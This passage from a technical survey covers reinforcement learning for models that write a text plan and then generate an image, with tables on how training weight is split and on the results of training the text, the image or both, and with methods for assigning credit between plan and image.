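Training programs usually average over actions, and the two parts can differ greatly in length. The table assumes a plan of 100 tokens. The first row has 576 image tokens, the number FUDOKI uses. The second has three denoising steps, because Liu and colleagues add noise in only three of their 25 steps. The other 22 are deterministic, so the policy chooses no action in them.

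| Image actions | Text's share of the weight, one average over all actions | Text's share, separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 576 tokens | 15% | 50% |
| 3 denoising steps | 97% | 50% |

Jiang and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, as DAPO does, to limit the influence of very long plans. Liu and colleagues average the text and the image steps separately and add the results with equal weight. This prevents the text from outweighing the image steps, but it brings back the length bias described earlier, now in the plans.

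Even equal shares can lead to unequal learning, because a denoising step changes the whole image at once and its gradient can be much larger than a token's. Liu and colleagues also use a learning rate 30 times as high for the image part as for the text part.

*CLEAR* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the image part by training on one randomly chosen denoising step per trajectory. The gradient is correct on average if the program multiplies that step's term by the number of steps. Otherwise, the image part has less weight in the gradient.

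### Training the text, the image or both

Jiang and colleagues tested each part on prompts about object attributes and prompts that require general knowledge. The last column measures the variety of images generated for one prompt.

| Trained part | Colour | Texture | Culture | Science | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no plan | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 6.98 |
| Plan | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 8.18 |
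| Image, no plan | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 6.26 |
| Both | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 8.20 |

Plans matter most for prompts that require knowledge, and different plans also lead to more varied images. The model in the third row wrote no plan, so that row doesn't isolate the effect of training only the image part. Comparing the second and fourth rows does isolate the benefit of also training the image part, which is tiny for colour and texture but larger for culture.

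Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which the model wrote its reasoning in every run except the last one in the table. A vision-language model assigned the alignment score by checking images for 150 prompts.

| Trained part | Alignment | GenEval | GenEval, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Text | 0.808 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.821 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
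| Image, no reasoning | 0.811 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Training both the text and image parts gave the best overall scores. The counting scores show why the text needs training too. Before reinforcement learning, writing out its reasoning lowered the model's counting score from 0.83 to 0.63. Training only the text more than made up for this loss, while training only the image part did not. The model that never wrote any reasoning still had the highest counting score, and its overall GenEval score was only 0.02 below that of the jointly trained model.

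In another run, Liu and colleagues trained the image part with a likelihood bound and the text part with GRPO. Training collapsed, although the bound had worked when they trained the image part alone. A substitute for the probability may therefore work when one part is trained alone but fail in joint training.

### Which part deserves the credit

A single image score can't distinguish errors in the plan from errors in the drawing. If the prompt asks for six cups and the plan describes five, but the image happens to show six, the update reinforces the mistaken plan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that good images can follow from flawed reasoning.

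One remedy is to draw several images from each plan and credit the plan with their average score. Another is to reward the plan and the image separately. In *From "What" to "How"* (2026), one reward model rates how faithful the reasoning is to the prompt, and another rates how well the image follows the reasoning. The second reward doesn't penalise the image part for drawing five cups when the plan wrongly asked for five. For images generated by unmasking, *Sketch Then Paint* (2026) gives more of the credit to the tokens that set the layout than to those that add detail.

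The problem grows when images are intermediate steps. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains Bagel to alternate between text and images before it answers a question in words. The checker scores only the answer. A vision-language model also rates each intermediate image for accuracy, coherence, usefulness and the risk of misleading the reader, and the training program adds these ratings to the image's advantage. The method raised Bagel's average score over seven benchmarks by 5.73 points. However, the ratings aren't potential-based shaping, so they could reward images that are rated useful but don't help the policy reach the right answer.
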